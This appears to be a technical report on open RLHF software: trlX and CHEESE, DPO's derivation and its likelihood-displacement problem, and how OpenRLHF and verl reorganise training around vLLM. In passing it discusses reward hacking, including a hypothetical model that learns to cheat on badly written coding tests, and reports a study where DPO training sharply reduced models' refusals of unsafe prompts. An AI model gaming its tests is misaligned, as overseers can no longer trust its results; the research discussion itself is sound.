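The paper is also unclear about the KL penalty, giving a coefficient of 0.005 in the main text, a tenth of what OpenAI used in 2020, and 0.01 in the appendix. The appendix lists a KL target of 6, the value OpenAI's 2019 controller used for descriptive text. According to the release notes, version 0.6.0 corrected the KL value that the code fed to this controller, and 0.7.0 changed how the code averaged the KL and fixed a bug in PPO's probability ratio. Anyone comparing drift between old trlX runs therefore needs to know which version produced each run.

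### CHEESE, the labelling tool

OpenAI had left out any way to collect people's choices, so CarperAI built CHEESE (Coadaptive Harness for Effective Evaluation, Steering, & Enhancement). A researcher writes a short program that supplies the items and defines what the labeller sees. CHEESE then puts the task on a web page and creates a login for each labeller. In one example, the labeller sees two images and picks the better one. CarperAI's *Custom Tasks in Gradio* also shows how to have a model label each text after the person has, so that the researcher can compare the two labels.

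CHEESE needs a separate message server, and unless the user restarts that server between sessions, a new session may show labellers leftover items from the last one. trlX's front page links to CHEESE as a separate library.

CarperAI (2022) published a release of CHEESE on 16 December 2022, and development stopped after a last change on 1 March 2023. Ecosyste.ms counted 303 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site GitHub) for CHEESE, against about 4,600 for trlX. Far more people seem to have wanted to train on preferences than to collect them, and free datasets from Anthropic and OpenAI made it easy to train without collecting any. Polygraph, another CarperAI side project, for studying deception and the inner workings of RLHF models, had six stars and received its last change in July 2023.

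### The other libraries of the time

RL4LMs, from the Allen Institute for AI, came out in the same month as trlX. Havrilla and colleagues call its range of tasks and measurements impressive, but say it was for mid-sized models and did not support offline training. That made it more useful for comparing algorithms than for training a large assistant.

Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat followed in 2023 and focused on speed. In Havrilla and colleagues' tests, DeepSpeed-Chat processed 2.1 samples per second per GPU with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and trlX processed 2.0. At 6.7 billion parameters, the figures were 0.44 and 0.41. DeepSpeed-Chat had a bigger lead at around 60 billion, but in that test it trained only adapters, while trlX trained half the layers. HPC-AI Tech's ColossalChat, also released in 2023, covered the same stages of fine-tuning, reward modelling and PPO for Meta's LLaMA models.

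It is hard to say when work on DeepSpeed-Chat and ColossalChat stopped, because each is a folder in a larger repository, and a recent change to that repository may be unrelated to RLHF.

### How trlX ended

Version 0.7.0 of *trlX* probably came out in June 2023, the date of the archived software that Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2023) asked users to cite. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the code to 8 January 2024, a month after the team presented its paper at a conference. CarperAI did not mark the repository as archived, so a visitor could easily think it was still being developed. In one later twelve-month period, Ecosyste.ms counted 244 new stars and no commits. Users opened seven issues during a similar period, and nobody replied to any of them.

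CarperAI's people had already left. A footnote in the paper describes part of the work as done "while at CarperAI". Castricato (2023), the lab's team lead, wrote in December that he was working on RLHF infrastructure at EleutherAI, and referred to his time at CarperAI and Stability AI in the past tense. Stability AI was also in trouble. When its chief executive stepped down in March 2024, Fortune (2024) described investor pressure, talks about selling the company and many senior departures over the previous year. These troubles may have contributed to CarperAI's end. Hugging Face's *CarperAI* page still offers 14 models for download, but of the lab's three online demos, one is paused and two show errors.

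### Did spreading RLHF help safety?

CarperAI presented open RLHF as good for safety, arguing in its announcement that the technique dramatically reduces risks such as misinformation and social bias, and that academics and independent researchers needed open models to study. Some people in AI safety thought RLHF did more to speed up AI than to make it safe. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, answered them on 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out.

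In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, not open libraries. Before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in what might go wrong with it. Someone had to build the basic version before anyone could test ideas about its failures. More ambitious schemes such as debate need the same parts, especially a reward learned from a costly human overseer.

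Christiano replied to the charge of speeding up AI by arguing that RLHF mattered little commercially, because imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. He guessed "wildly" that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Others worried that RLHF hides bad behaviour without removing it. He answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it helps them produce realistic cases of a model misleading its overseer.

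The commercial point drew the strongest objection. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one critic argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success led to about $10 billion in extra AI investment. Christiano gave more credit to the chat format, easy access, and the public not having noticed how good the models already were. He accepted that $10 billion was plausible after the critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic thought this kind of investment sped up AI progress more than average.

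The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become notorious for hostile replies, as evidence that imitation was not a good enough substitute for RLHF in a commercial product. The argument depended on an outsider's guess that Bing had been trained without RLHF.

Another commenter argued that the safety work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano rightly replied that doing something earlier or differently has effects of its own, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. The objection he found most compelling was that most follow-up work to RLHF hadn't worked well with GPT-3. That weakens his case for starting early, since part of the benefit was supposed to come from building on the basic method.

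This leaves it largely unclear whether trlX was a good idea. OpenAI and Anthropic already had their own RLHF code, so a free library probably did little to speed up the leading companies. It did help smaller developers, and its benefit to safety depended on whether safety researchers used it.

### What passed on

trlX took code from TRL at the start. About 40 of trlX's 337 commits are credited to TRL's author, Leandro von Werra, and CarperAI (2023) listed him first among the creators of version 0.5.0, although he worked at Hugging Face. Most likely, CarperAI began with a copy of TRL and kept its commit history. Less code seems to have passed from trlX to TRL. Havrilla and colleagues say that TRL later expanded "in a manner similar to trlX", adding DeepSpeed through Accelerate, but the two teams may just have had the same problem to solve.

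TRL was the natural place for users to go, since both libraries work with Hugging Face's models. ILQL was harder to adopt because an ILQL model needs extra layers and its own code for generating text, so people can't run it like any other language model. Training on comparisons without a reward model caught on through DPO, which appeared in May 2023 and produces an ordinary language model.

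## What did direct preference optimization take out of the code?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removed the reward model, the value model and the sampling of answers from the training loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a language model on comparison data with a single loss function that takes only a few lines of code. It started from the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had given for the best policy under a KL penalty.

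### From the KL penalty to the loss

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Rafailov and colleagues prove this by rearranging PPO's objective, the average reward minus the KL penalty, into two terms. One is the KL divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$, and the other doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

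The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over every possible answer, which no program can calculate. Even for answers of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the sum has about $10^{94}$ terms. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by taking logarithms and solving for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left(\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

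They then put this reward into the formula for paired comparisons, which uses only the gap between the two scores. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so both scores include the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ and it cancels. The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Let $d(y) = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the log ratio for an answer, which shows how much training has changed its probability. If $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

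$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_w) - d(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

This is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that $\beta\,d(y)$ has taken the place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward. They also proved that the substitution rules nothing out: for any reward function, some policy has an implicit reward that differs from it only by a constant for each prompt, and such a constant never changes which answer wins. (One line in the paper's appendix swaps the two answers, so anyone writing code from the paper should use the version in the main text.)

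### Two models with the same loss

Suppose beta is 0.1, and the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −52. Training moves the chosen answer to −48 and the rejected one to −55. The log ratios are +2 and −3, so the margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. Before training, both log ratios were 0 and the loss was 0.693.

Suppose instead that training moves the chosen answer's log probability from −50 to −53 and the rejected one's from −52 to −60. The log ratios are −3 and −8, so the margin is again 0.5 and the loss is again 0.474. But the chosen answer is about 20 times less likely than it was before training. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers must have become more likely, and the loss doesn't show which ones.

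Each update is meant to raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. The update is weighted by how wrong the model is about the pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.38 in both examples above, and nearly 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so beta doesn't firmly limit how far a pair can move. Lambert's *Lecture 6* describes several variants of DPO, including IPO, which was meant to curb this overfitting. IPO aims for a fixed difference of $1/(2\beta)$ between the two log ratios. With beta at 0.1, the target is 5. Both examples hit it exactly, so IPO doesn't distinguish them either.

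### What the code lost and kept

| Part | In PPO code | In DPO code |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Trains the reward model | Trains the policy |
| Reward model | A separate network | None |
| Value model | A separate network | None |
| Sampling | The policy writes new answers for every batch | None; the policy learns from answers already in the dataset |
| Reference model | Measures drift on the policy's new answers | Gives the starting probability of each answer in the dataset |
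| Beta | Sets the penalty; some code adjusts it during a run | A fixed number in the loss |

DPO code loads two networks instead of four. Because the reference model and the answers never change, a program can run the reference model over the whole dataset once, save the log-probabilities and unload it, so that only one network stays in memory. Lambert says this halves peak memory use. Two later variants, ORPO and SimPO, don't use a reference model. With either one, anyone who wants to measure how far training has moved the policy has to keep a copy of the original model and write the measurement code separately.

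Beta also works differently in DPO. OpenAI's 2019 controller could adjust it because PPO keeps producing new answers on which to measure the KL divergence. A DPO program produces no new answers and compares the policy with the reference model only on the dataset's answers, so the policy could drift far from the reference model on other answers without changing the loss.

### What researchers can no longer see

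With PPO, a researcher can score any answer with the reward model and compare the score with a person's opinion. DPO allows something similar, since anyone with the policy and the reference model can calculate the implicit reward. The original DPO code calculates it for both answers in every pair. The chosen answer's implicit reward would be +0.2 in the first worked example and −0.3 in the second, where the negative value shows that the chosen answer has become less likely.

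But the implicit reward cannot serve as an independent check on the policy. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives back the policy itself. Every DPO model is therefore exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, so researchers can't use that reward to detect reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues' test for reward hacking needed a fixed reward model, so anyone repeating it on a DPO model has to train one separately. Rafailov and colleagues saw their dialogue model get slightly worse late in training, and left open whether this was a form of reward hacking.

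The loss of sampling probably matters more. PPO has to generate answers throughout training, so showing some of them to a person takes almost no extra work. A DPO run can finish without the policy generating any text. The original DPO code has an option to generate samples at each evaluation, and this is the only part of the program that shows users what their model is writing. According to SourcePulse's *direct-preference-optimization*, a summary of the repository, the documentation recommends turning it off because sampling is slow when the model is spread over several GPUs.

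### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Several groups noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answers, as in the second worked example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied where the lost probability goes. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

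In their first experiments, they used only one prompt for each DPO run. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, and its score depends on how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. DPO pushes the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with "Yes" at +2, "No" at −2 and "Never" at −3, and that "No" is chosen over "Never". The difference is +1, so training pushes the state upwards. Each unit of movement raises the score of "Yes" by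 2 and lowers the scores of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, which reduces the loss, but "Yes" becomes more likely.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. To test the score, they used it to rank the pairs in two public datasets, then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In UltraFeedback, one of these datasets, training on groups with higher scores always lowered the probability of the chosen answers more. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had suggested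 as a warning sign, didn't predict these drops.

In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues used two models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had each model write two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and used another model to label the answers as refusals or not. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties, which were common because both answers were refusals for over 70% of prompts. They then used DPO to train each model on 85% of its own data. On those prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the remaining prompts were similar. The researchers had not tried to keep the models helpful, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the result.

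They fixed this by training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, which raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Adding an ordinary imitation loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. Training on SORRY-Bench's own answers, which came from a variety of models and had human labels, caused no displacement.

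This was a narrow test, with two fairly small models and only unsafe prompts in the training data. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has worked well for general instruction-following, where displacement may usually be harmless. But the set-up was a natural one, because any developer who trains a fairly safe model on its own answers to make it safer will collect many pairs of refusals. The loss would fall as expected, and the implicit rewards would show the chosen refusals becoming less likely, but not whether the model was replacing them with other refusals or with dangerous instructions. To find that out, the developer would have to read new answers from the model.

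### DPO against PPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO was at least as good as PPO. In their most controlled test, they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 runs with different methods and settings, DPO got the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, even compared with PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

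They also trained a model with 6 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using OpenAI's comparisons. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. People who compared the two directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

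The PPO baseline in these comparisons may have been weak. Rafailov and colleagues cite version 0.6.0 of trlX for it, the last version before the fix to PPO's probability ratio, though they did improve the settings and rescale the rewards. For dialogue, they took an already trained PPO model from trlX's examples and couldn't get it to beat a smaller model with no preference training. Their stand-in for PPO was to generate 128 answers and keep the one that a reward model scored highest, and DPO did about as well.

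Later comparisons slightly favoured PPO and similar methods. Lambert says DPO came out "a hair behind" in three studies, two that changed the algorithm but kept the data the same and one on the role of fresh answers from the policy. The most likely reason is that DPO learns from answers written before training began, by an earlier version of the model or by another model, while PPO learns from what the policy writes during training. Lambert thinks displacement may be another reason. In a variant called online DPO, the policy writes new answers during training and these are labelled immediately, which puts sampling back into the training loop.

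DPO's defenders mostly accept that there is a gap but argue that it matters little. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning can ultimately achieve better results, but still recommends that most people start with DPO, because the base model and the data affect the result far more than the algorithm does. A team that can run DPO quickly and cheaply can try many datasets in the time it would take to get PPO working. ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* similarly argued that training without sampling is much simpler and that DPO seemed "here to stay". This is convincing for a university group with a few GPUs. But the studies Lambert cites compare the models' performance, and a team that picks DPO on those grounds still has to add its own checks on what the model writes.

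### The code and recipes that followed

The reference code for DPO trains a model in two stages, first by imitation and then with DPO, and works with most of the text-generating models in Hugging Face's format. SourcePulse counted 2,876 stars for it but found that nobody had changed it for a year. Other researchers have built on it. For example, rycolab's *ODPO* adds a loss that requires a bigger margin when one answer is much better than the other. Because the DPO loss is so short, it was easy to copy into larger libraries, and the repository's inactivity has therefore done little harm.

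Lambert recalls that people did not find data and settings that worked for DPO until about the autumn of 2023. Two chat models, Hugging Face's Zephyr and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2, then made the method popular. Hugging Face published the code for Zephyr that November in its alignment handbook, a collection of scripts and settings for repeating whole training runs. According to ecosyste.ms, Hugging Face added a comparison of DPO with two related methods in January 2024 and, a month later, a recipe for Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles.

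The handbook's recipe for SmolLM3, a small open model, followed on 24 July 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *alignment-handbook*. Work on the handbook has since slowed. In July, beam's *Is huggingface/alignment-handbook still actively maintained?* (2026) rated the project as stalling and dated its last change to 8 April 2026. SourcePulse's *alignment-handbook* notes that reproducing the results requires PyTorch 2.1.2, a version from 2023. Requiring that version helps anyone repeating the Zephyr run, but it will get harder to install on new machines.

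These recipes still used comparison data, but most of it no longer came from people. UltraFeedback, which Lambert calls the first prominent dataset of its kind, contains ratings by a strong language model. Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's recipe from November 2024, expanded on UltraFeedback's method and included answers from the model being trained, so that DPO would use the kind of text that model writes.

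The institute's next major recipe, Olmo 3, made its pairs differently, taking the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. SmolLM3's developers independently arrived at the same pairing. The idea, called delta learning, is that the difference in quality between the answers matters more than which models wrote them. Such pairs may also reduce displacement, since Razin and colleagues recommend pairs that differ clearly. But the labels record only which model wrote each answer. OpenAI's 2020 data included labellers' notes, whereas a researcher who finds an odd preference in a model trained on these pairs can only look at the habits of the two Qwen models.

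Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how the company built its 3-billion-parameter model from public datasets and training frameworks. Outsiders can therefore follow the entire process, including the DPO stage, in far more detail than they can for the leading commercial models.

### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO has become one stage among several. Lambert reports that Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were both trained with it after supervised fine-tuning, on answers that include the model's reasoning. Liquid AI trained LFM2, released in November 2025, with a version of DPO that adjusts for length, refreshed some of the data along the way, and finished with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. For Nemotron 3, a month later, Nvidia scored the data with a reward model, then combined DPO with a related method in a single stage. That recipe still includes a learned reward model, which researchers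 could inspect if they had a copy, but it is used before the policy starts training.

Lambert sees DPO as a way to get a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it helps most in recipes like Olmo's, which combine training data from many other models. He also thinks most labs have enough engineers to use methods that can produce better models.

The software reflects this split. In Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison of nine libraries, five offered ready-made preference training. TRL had the widest choice of methods, while in OpenRLHF and torchtune DPO was the only preference method. The libraries without preference training included PRIME-RL, PipelineRL and verl, which concentrate on reinforcement learning.

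## Why did OpenRLHF and verl rebuild the training loop?

DPO doesn't need sampling, but PPO and GRPO need fresh answers throughout a run, and generating them was the slowest part of training. OpenRLHF, first released in August 2023, and ByteDance's verl, released in 2024, used vLLM, an engine built for serving language models to many users at once, to generate the answers and reorganised the rest of the loop around it. Training became several times faster, but vLLM and the training code now both calculate the policy's probabilities, with slightly different results.

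### Four large models and one slow step

A policy with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and a large A100, the usual data-centre GPU at the time, holds 80 GB. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced verl, used 4 bytes per parameter for the gradients and 4 more for each of the optimiser's records. Adam keeps two such records, so updating the policy takes at least 980 GB, including the parameters. A critic of the same size needs the same amount, and the frozen reference and reward models need 140 GB each. The total is about 2.2 TB, or 28 GPUs, before the policy generates any text.

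Sampling and updating also suit different arrangements of the hardware. Sampling produces one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all the weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. An update processes all the tokens of a finished answer together, which keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy. On eight GPUs, a 7-billion-parameter model might train best when split across all eight, but sample fastest as four copies, each split across two GPUs.

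In four papers, estimates of the share of run time spent on sampling range from 49% to over 90%. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says it is often over 90%. An earlier paper with the same title (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured 80% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) reports more than 70% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with verl. A test in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found 49% for answers of ordinary length and 58% for longer ones.

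Reasoning models make the problem worse because the whole batch must wait for its longest answer. *AM-Thinking-v1* reports a speed of about 28 tokens per second for each answer when one engine generates 16 long answers at once. At that speed, an answer of 32,000 tokens takes 19 minutes, and GPUs that finish early are idle until it is done.

### How OpenRLHF divides the work

OpenRLHF combines three existing tools. Ray starts programs on many machines and passes data between them, vLLM generates the answers, and DeepSpeed, the Microsoft library that trlX also used, updates the weights. The original design put the policy, critic, reference model and reward model on separate GPUs.

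In each PPO step, vLLM first generates answers to a batch of prompts, using its own copy of the policy. Ray passes the answers to the reward model, reference model and critic, which can all run at the same time. The program subtracts the KL penalty and calculates the advantages. DeepSpeed then updates the policy and the critic, and the program sends the policy's new weights to vLLM for the next batch. With a 70-billion-parameter policy on 32 GPUs, sending the weights took 112 of 4,489 seconds.

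vLLM gets much of its speed from the way it manages memory. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. vLLM keeps these results in small blocks and wastes less than 4% of the space, which lets it work on more answers at once. It also starts a new answer as soon as another finishes.

In the 2024 tests, Hu and colleagues compared OpenRLHF with a version of DeepSpeed-Chat that they had tuned and partly repaired. For a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,024 prompts, sampling took 263 seconds with OpenRLHF and 590 with DeepSpeed-Chat. Updates were slower with OpenRLHF, at 171 seconds compared with 126, probably because they used only half of the 16 GPUs. Giving each model its own GPUs leaves many of them idle at any moment. The main example in OpenRLHF's current documentation instead puts all the models on the same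 eight GPUs.

OpenRLHF gained a new training engine, Molt, in 2026. The documentation describes it as a backend built on Automodel that is more powerful than DeepSpeed and can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Users keep the same workflow when Molt calculates the model updates.

### How verl coordinates the models

In most earlier systems, every GPU ran its own program, and the programs had to send and receive data at matching points. Anyone who changed what one model passed to another had to edit all the programs involved. A single program that directs every operation on every GPU is easier to change, but a large language model involves so many operations that sending the instructions takes too long.

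verl combines the two designs. One controller runs the overall flow: it asks the policy for answers, passes them to the other models for scoring, and then starts the update. Inside each model, every GPU has its own controller and does its share of the arithmetic without waiting for central instructions. The answers and scores travel directly between GPUs, so the central controller doesn't hold them up.

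A verl user can therefore write a training algorithm as a short, ordinary program. PPO takes eight lines, and Sheng and colleagues show how five more can add a separate harm constraint, following Peking University's Safe RLHF. The program reuses the reward model code to create a cost model, which scores harm, and calls that model on every batch. The 2024 version of OpenRLHF could also run several reward models at once, and its developers suggested using them to score usefulness and harmfulness separately. Both frameworks made it easy to add a separate harm score, but the user still had to supply a model that could recognise harm.

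verl's other main idea concerns the policy's weights. OpenRLHF's original design kept two copies of the policy, one for sampling and one for training. verl uses the same GPUs for both and rearranges the weights in between. Suppose training cuts the policy into quarters and gives GPUs 1 to 4 one quarter each, in order. For sampling, each GPU needs half of the model. The obvious arrangement pairs GPU 1 with GPU 2, and GPU 3 with GPU 4. But then GPU 2 needs the second half of the model while it holds the second quarter, which is no use for sampling, and it has to store both.

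verl pairs GPU 1 with GPU 3, and GPU 2 with GPU 4. GPUs 1 and 2 now need the first half, of which each already has a quarter, and GPUs 3 and 4 need the second half. Each GPU fetches one missing quarter and stores nothing twice. If training used eight GPUs, with two copies of the policy, DeepSpeed-Chat's method would have each GPU fetch seven-eighths of the model. In the experiments, verl cut the time for switching between training and sampling by 55% on average.

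verl also searches for the best way to place the models. Sharing all the GPUs was fastest with up to 64 of them, while larger clusters often did better with some models kept apart. The models don't have to be the same size, and one test paired a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and critic. That matters for safety because developers expect larger reward models to judge answers better.

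### Which framework is faster?

Sheng and colleagues, who built verl, found it more than three times as fast as OpenRLHF. A year later, Hu and colleagues, who built OpenRLHF, found it faster than verl. Both frameworks had changed in the meantime, and the tests differed. The verl team ran PPO on up to 128 GPUs and fixed every answer at 1,024 tokens, so no GPU had to wait for an unusually long answer. The OpenRLHF team trained reasoning models on a single machine with eight GPUs and allowed answers of up to 8,000 tokens.

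Some of OpenRLHF's reported speed-ups need correcting. The 2025 paper gives average speed-ups over verl of 1.22, 1.42 and 1.68 for its three model sizes, but the timings in the same table give 1.15, 1.18 and 1.39. It also reports a 3.6-fold speed-up over DeepSpeed-Chat, based on a DeepSpeed-Chat time of 855.09 seconds. The 2024 paper reports the same time, so the team probably compared a new version of OpenRLHF with an old measurement of DeepSpeed-Chat.

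The most useful comparison for an outsider comes from Meta, which makes neither verl nor TRL. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried both before choosing one to train models that detect posts breaking Meta's rules. With a 7-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, verl processed 4,600 tokens per second per GPU on a moderation task, and TRL 1,854. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the figures were 1,500 and 730. These counts include prompt tokens, which may be why the moderation task, with its long prompts, looks so much faster.

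verl has since become the system to beat. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, predict how long each answer will be, group prompts with similar predictions, and keep sampling while the trainer works. On Huawei's Ascend chips, their system needed up to 62.5% less time per training step than verl.

| Tested by | Faster system | Compared with | Speed-up |
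|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2024 | OpenRLHF | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned | 1.8 to 2.5 times |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | verl | DeepSpeed-Chat 0.14.0 | 3.67 times on average |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | verl | OpenRLHF 0.2.5 | 3.25 times on average |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2024 | verl | NeMo-Aligner 0.2.0 | 12.52 times on average |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | OpenRLHF 0.8.5 | verl 0.4.0 | 1.15 to 1.39 times, recalculated |
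| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | OpenRLHF | TRL | 3.1 times |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | verl | TRL | 2.1 to 2.5 times |
| Chikhi and colleagues, 2026 | Their own scheduler | verl | Up to 2.7 times |

Researchers need code they can read and check, as well as code that runs fast. In 2025, OpenRLHF's core code had 8,523 lines, TRL's had 19,071 and verl's had 32,325. A researcher checking for a mistake like OpenAI's reversed sign has about a quarter as much code to read in OpenRLHF as in verl.

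### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The update rule at the start of this report assumes that the policy being trained generated the answers, which researchers call on-policy training. When vLLM generates the answers and a separate program trains the policy, this assumption is only approximately true, even if both use the same weights. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions and the precision of each step. vLLM and the training software handle these differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities.

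The differences can be large. Yao, Liu and colleagues compared vLLM with FSDP, PyTorch's tool for sharding a model, and found tokens that had a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other. PPO limits how far a probability can change, but in OpenRLHF this limit doesn't detect the mismatch, because the training engine recalculates the probabilities of the sampled tokens and both of the probabilities being compared therefore come from that engine.

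In some runs the mismatch stops the model from learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia et al., 2026) describes how this happened with MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model whose reward wouldn't rise. Its developers traced most of the error to the last layer, and training recovered when they ran that layer at higher precision. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, can also develop a mismatch because the sampler and the trainer may choose different sub-networks for the same token. One remedy is to record the sampler's choices and reuse them in training.

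A more general remedy is truncated importance sampling, which *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* presents as a simple correction that makes training more stable. It multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap $C$:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(a)},\; C\right) A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{train}}(a)$$

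Here $a$ is the token, $\pi_{\text{sample}}$ is the sampler's probability and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ is the trainer's. Suppose there are three possible tokens, the sampler draws 100 times, and the cap is 2.

| Token | Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | Ratio | Times drawn | Weighted count, no cap | Weighted count, cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
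| No | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Maybe | 0.01 | 0.11 | 11 | 1 | 11 | 2 |

Without a cap, the weighted counts match what the trainer itself would have drawn. But the single "Maybe" counts eleven times, and the next 100 draws might contain none or three, so the updates would vary widely from one set of draws to the next. The cap makes them steadier but gives "Maybe" much less influence than it should have.

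The documentation page *training inference mismatch* for Swift, another open framework, gives a formula for the share of samples that effectively still count after weighting. In this example, that share is 50% without the cap and 97% with it. Swift can also log such measurements without changing the training, so a researcher can measure the mismatch before deciding whether to correct it.

LeonEricsson (2025) proposed the correction for TRL's GRPO code in August, in *Truncated Importance Sampling to address rollout-training mismatch*, and szrlee (2025) submitted a broader set of corrections to verl in October. OpenRLHF offers several versions, including one that ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a chosen range. Its documentation lists them as advanced options, and the main example doesn't use them.

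Asynchronous training adds a second source of disagreement. The sampler keeps generating answers while the trainer updates the policy, so that GPUs don't sit idle, but some answers then come from an older version of the policy. Developers accept this because sampling is slow. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute used 20 machines for sampling and 8 for training its 32-billion-parameter model, and the trainer still spent 75% of its time waiting for answers. OpenRLHF added asynchronous training in May 2025.

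### Repeating a safety experiment

Suppose a university team trains a model on coding tasks with badly written tests, and the model starts to cheat after 300 updates. A second team uses the same starting weights, prompts and random seed, but a newer version of vLLM. At first the token probabilities in the two runs differ only by tiny amounts. Then one of those differences changes a token, which changes the rest of that answer, the update computed from it, and every answer the model writes afterwards. If the second model never cheats, the teams can't easily tell whether the first one cheated by chance or because of the software.

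This could easily happen to people who follow the same instructions. OpenRLHF's documentation recommends vLLM 0.29.0 but also offers an installation with whichever version is latest. A user who switches from DeepSpeed to Molt changes the training software instead. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about runs on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) advises readers to suspect the sampling engine when they can no longer reproduce their training curves.

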